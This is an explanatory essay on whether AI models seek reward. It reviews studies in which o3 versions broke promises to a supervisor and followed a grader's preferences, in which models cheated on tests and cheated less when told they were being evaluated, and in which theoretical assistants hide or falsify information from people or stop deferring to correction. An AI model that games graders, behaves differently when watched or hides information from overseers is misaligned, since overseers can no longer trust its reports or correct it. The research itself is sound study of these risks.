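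It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model wants reward, because a model that does what its developers intend and one that does what earns reward will act alike as long as the intended behaviour is also what earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The team, from the evaluation group Apollo Research and from OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

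They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader, the automated process that scores answers during training, rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. The team used documents instead of stating this in the prompt because a capable model might recognize such a statement as a test.

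Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, even though it could not complete its task without the tool. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9 percent when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Later versions also sided with the grader more often on trivial matters of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. In one transcript, which the team picked as a striking case, a user asks for an odd number, a stray block of data indicates that the grader rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

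This is the best evidence so far against a strong reading of Turner's view, because more reinforcement learning made the model more responsive to what it had learned about the grader. But the o3 copies did not alter a score or rewrite a grader in these tests, though some versions searched for the grading script and read it in up to a third of trials on tests that invited this. The result also comes from a limited set of coding and honesty tests, and OpenAI trained the model further before releasing it. Turner's conditions, which include an attempt to influence the signal, have not been met.

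The method does not show why a model follows its grader. The model may value the reward itself, or it may have some other aim and want to keep its developers from training that aim away. Only the first kind of model resembles AlphaGo++, which would be satisfied by an endless series of +1s. The second kind would stop trying to please the grader once the grader could no longer affect it. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* does not settle whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to align, but considers the case that it does strongest for the second kind.

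Anthropic has found related signs inside its own models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the o3 study by Højmark and colleagues, cites the company's published report on Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. Højmark and colleagues also report that when Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. The representation was therefore contributing to its score. However, a model can be aware of a grader without valuing the grader's verdict.

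### Cheating on loose tasks

In most of what developers call reward hacking, a model finds a way to pass the tests without doing the work, but doesn't tamper with the reward process itself. It can do this out of narrow habit, without considering reward at all. Still, this kind of cheating does seem to be connected to wanting reward. When Højmark and colleagues applied their method to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. They also cite a study of reward hacking in production training that Anthropic published in late 2025, in which learning to cheat on coding tasks increased misaligned behaviour in other situations.

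Penalizing the cheating that a monitor catches can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, much as the apple-gathering agent learned to move its blocks slowly. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which Turner coauthored, tests a method that fits his picture of reward as something that shapes parts of a network. When the monitor detects a hack, training changes only a designated set of parameters, which the developers delete afterwards. In small models with simple monitors, the deletion also prevented hacks that the monitors could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task.

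Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely than earlier models to cheat on complex tasks. But a lower rate can have more than one cause. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious forbidden shortcut, and the model took it in 34 percent of attempts. Adding a line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the figure to 7 percent. The same line lowered the figure for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent.

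These results come from a couple of days' work, and the author calls them very tentative. A model would also show this drop if it behaved well because it expected a grader to reward honesty, or if it took the extra line as a sign that the testers did not want shortcuts.

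## Does treating the reward signal as evidence remove the incentive?

Russell proposes removing the incentive by building machines to maximize actual reward instead of the reward signal. On page 208 he compares actual reward to "brownie points in heaven", which the machine accumulates but never sees. The signal is at best a tally of those points. A machine that takes control of the tally gains no points by doing so, and it can no longer learn whether its actions are earning any. A rational learner designed to make this distinction therefore "has an incentive to avoid any kind of wireheading".

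### What a false report costs

Suppose a machine must choose between two actions, A and B. One is worth 1 to the machine's owner and the other 0, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Before the machine chooses, the owner sends a report saying which is which. If the machine leaves the report alone, it picks the action worth 1. If it overwrites the report with praise for A, it knows that it wrote the praise itself, so it still has to guess, and its choice is worth 0.5 on average. A machine that maximizes the reward signal would overwrite the report anyway.

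The cost of overwriting depends on how much the machine has left to learn. If it gives A a probability q of being the better course, it earns 1 with the report and max(q, 1 − q) without it. An overwritten report therefore costs

1 − max(q, 1 − q) = min(q, 1 − q)

This is 0.1 when q is 0.9, and 0.001 when q is 0.999. A machine that is already certain neither loses nor gains by overwriting the signal, so unlike AlphaGo++ it has no reason to do so. But indifference protects the signal less well than a positive reason to keep it accurate. If waiting for the report reduced the machine's payoff by 0.01, it would do better to act without the report as soon as q passed 0.99.

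### Assistance games

The formal setting for Russell's proposal is the assistance game, which he and his colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state of the environment, a_H and a_R are the human's and the assistant's actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the assistant starts with only a probability distribution over the possibilities. Both aim for the highest expected total of R. The assistant chooses its actions from the history of states and actions alone, so the human's orders and corrections matter to it as clues to θ.

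In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that treating the reward signal as evidence "also solves the wireheading problem". He imagines a robot whose reward is hearing its owner say "thank you". A strong enough robot would hold her at gunpoint until she had said it a million times. But if the robot treats the words only as evidence that it has done what she wanted, it gains nothing by extorting them. Alexander adds that making the idea work involves "a lot of controversial math", and he refers readers to deeper criticisms of CIRL, including an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk.

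### An agent that believes its own forgery

Alexander's robot has to understand that thanks given at gunpoint mean nothing. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, the paper Russell cites as a possible solution, show what happens to an agent that doesn't make this allowance. In their model, a true utility function u\* gives the value of each state s. A person or program observes the state and sends out an honest reward, u\*(s), but the agent receives

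r = d_s(u\*(s))

where d_s is a delusion function, which can distort the reward in state s much as the delusion box distorts observations. The agent does not know u\* and uses the rewards it receives to work out which of several candidate functions is the true one.

Treating the reward signal as evidence is not enough to prevent wireheading. In one example, a chess-playing agent considers two candidate utility functions. Both assign 0 to a neutral position, but the first assigns −1 to a lost game and the second assigns +1. The first is the true one, and the agent gives it a probability of 2/3. The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report 1. Because only the second candidate assigns 1 to a lost game, the agent would then conclude that the second is true and that it had done perfectly. It therefore values this plan at 1 and the neutral position at 0. Everitt and Hutter prove that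 an agent that learns in this way, with no further restriction, values every action exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learner does.

Their solution restricts the actions the agent may take. Let B(r|s) be the probability the agent gives to receiving reward r in state s, and C(r|s) the probability it gives to r being the true value of s. The agent may take an action only if

B(r|s) = C(r|s)

for every reward r and every state s that might result. Losing with a rigged sensor breaks this rule, because the agent is certain to receive 1 but thinks there is only a one in three chance that a lost game is worth 1. Among the permitted actions, the agent's expected value no longer depends on the reward it will receive, only on the resulting states and its present beliefs about the candidates. Losing is then worth 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · (+1) = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still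 learn from the rewards that actually arrive.

Designers who use this method don't have to list the ways of tampering in advance. But they must give the agent two sets of beliefs that agree whenever nobody has tampered, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee this. Their proof covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward, and they tested the idea only in a toy model with 20 states. They also considered an agent that scores its plans by its current beliefs, much as a planner can keep using its current reward function. Over many steps, that agent would have a reason to avoid learning, to keep its future aims similar to its current ones.

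Russell's conclusion that treating the signal as evidence removes the incentive therefore holds only if the machine also discounts evidence it has manufactured.

### Reports that nobody forged

A machine that discounts rewards it has forged may still be unable to tell which other rewards are false. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied environments in which some states display a reward that differs from the true one. They compared an agent that maximizes the displayed reward with one that treats it only as evidence of the true reward, as Russell recommends. Even with at most two corrupt states, both agents can do almost as badly as possible. In the worst case with ten suspect states, they lose an average of 0.9 per step out of a possible 1.

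The second agent does badly because it learns a state's reward only by visiting it. If a state falsely displays a high reward, nothing the agent sees elsewhere contradicts it, so the agent may stay there permanently. Everitt and colleagues conclude that such agents are "not fail-safe solutions".

The agent can do much better if it can learn about a state's reward from other states. Suppose at most k states produce false reports. The agent can find the true rewards if it can check each state from one known to be safe, or if it can check each from more than 2k states and take a majority vote. If two states produce false reports, for example, checking from five is enough. CIRL offers some of this protection, because a person's choice of action gives the machine information about future states as well as the present one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) therefore rates data from human actions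 as much safer than ordinary reward data, though it also notes worrying failure modes.

One such failure is misreading the person. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a CIRL agent misreads its supervisor's action in a certain state as a sign that she wants to stay there, and concludes that the state is far better than it is. Majority voting won't correct this if the agent makes the same mistake everywhere. The agent isn't wireheading, since it has no incentive to be deceived, but its owner may be no better off than if it were.

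### A machine that has finished learning

A machine in an assistance game accepts correction because it might learn something from it. Yudkowsky objects that once the machine has learned all it can about what people want and is certain of its conclusion, it has no further reason to defer to them, even if that conclusion is wrong.

Russell concedes part of this in a proof in his endnotes. A robot can carry out a plan at once, or first give its owner, Harriet, the chance to switch it off. Let u be the plan's value to Harriet and P(u) the robot's probability density for u. Acting at once is worth the integral of u · P(u) over all values of u. Deferring is worth the same integral over positive values only, because Harriet stops the plan whenever u is negative. So deferring is never worse, and it is strictly better unless the robot is certain she would not object.

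If the robot is certain and right, its failure to defer does no harm. But Russell also describes how it could become certain of something false. The robot assumes that a paperclip is worth at least 25 cents to Harriet and that a paperclip and a staple are together worth a dollar. It offers her four paperclips for a staple, and she refuses. Her refusal makes sense if she values a paperclip at less than 20 cents, but the robot has ruled that out, so it decides she has made a mistake. The mistake would be smallest if a paperclip were worth exactly 25 cents, so each further refusal makes the robot surer of that figure, until it is certain.

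Russell responds by giving the robot initial beliefs that rule nothing out, such as a bell curve that extends over all possible values. He expects machines to remain "perennially uncertain about human preferences". This avoids complete certainty, but as the example of A and B shows, a correction is worth very little to a machine that is almost certain. Alexander raises the opposite problem, that a robot that considered every conceivable preference might never generalize. It would then learn only what a paperclip was worth to one person in one room at one particular minute.

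### Hiding things for the person's benefit

Even a machine that is still uncertain and fully shares its owner's goals may tamper with what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024), which Russell coauthored, examines games in which neither player sees everything. It defines interference as an action that gives the human less information than another action with otherwise the same effects.

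Some findings by Emmons and colleagues support Russell. In one example, an assistant tries to install software on a computer that isn't recording errors, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human can then run an experiment that earns 1 if the software is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without more information she shouldn't run it, since she would lose 0.5 on average. If the assistant first turns on the error log, she can run the experiment only when it will work, and the two of them earn 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its own failures, whereas training on human feedback can reward a system for hiding them. Emmons and colleagues also prove that an assistant with no information the human lacks never needs to interfere with her observations, provided she plays optimally.

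An assistant that knows more than the human may have to hide some information from her to convey other information. In another example, she asks for a list of available versions of a program. The assistant knows which ones will work with her other software but cannot tell her, so its best move is to remove the others from the list. If it could send her a message without giving anything up, it would not need to hide them.

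The assistant may also interfere to find out what she wants. If she has to choose between two computers of the same type, her choice doesn't show which type she prefers. The assistant can make one of them look like the other type and see which she picks. It doesn't need to do this if she and the assistant can communicate freely.

Human error can give an assistant another motive to withhold information. Suppose one of two settings is better than the other, by either 1 or 7, and people choose wrongly more often when the difference is small. A full manual gives the exact difference, while a summary shows only which setting is better. In Emmons and colleagues' version, the human earns about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant withholds the manual.

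The assistant interferes for the human's benefit, so none of this is wireheading. But the disguised computer is a problem for Russell's argument, which relies on the machine's interest in information to keep it from tampering. Here that interest leads the machine to falsify what a person sees. Someone who caught an assistant doing this could not tell from the act alone whether it was working for or against her.

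### How far researchers have built it

Before *AssistanceZero*, researchers had solved only small assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues, who include Russell, studied one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human builds a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

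Their method extends AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero's search requires the reward and the next state, but this assistant is given neither the plan nor the human's next action. The team therefore trained the network to predict both and used the predictions in the search.

With a simulated human, the resulting assistant built 27 percent of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. The best assistant trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that doesn't search ahead, built 7 percent. In a separate comparison, an assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3 percent, and the new one built 26 percent. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. Players were impressed that the new assistant would break other wrong blocks after they had broken one or two similar ones.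 The team did not compare it with an assistant fully trained on human feedback, because that method was hard to apply to the game.

These results show that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from what a person does, but they don't show whether it would wirehead. The assistant could move around and place or break blocks, and none of these actions could change how its reward was calculated. The training program also knew the true plan and scored the assistant against it, so the reward did not depend on anyone's report.

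Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that, for language models, a second model could judge whether the assistant had completed a task. An assistant that fooled only the user would still score badly. But the judge's verdict would be another reward signal, so the assistant might learn to produce what the judge rewards, much as later versions of o3 increasingly followed their grader.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell also coauthored, gives the first efficient algorithms proven to learn to play repeated assistance games well. The human and the assistant start without a common language and learn to coordinate over many rounds. In the long run, they earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share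 unless RP = NP, which would mean that computers using randomness could quickly solve a large class of apparently hard problems. The human's preferences may change between rounds, but not in response to how the game goes. After each round, the assistant sees the reward that the pair actually earned. The proofs therefore assume an accurate reward signal that the assistant cannot alter, and Russell's wireheading argument is about cases where that assumption fails.
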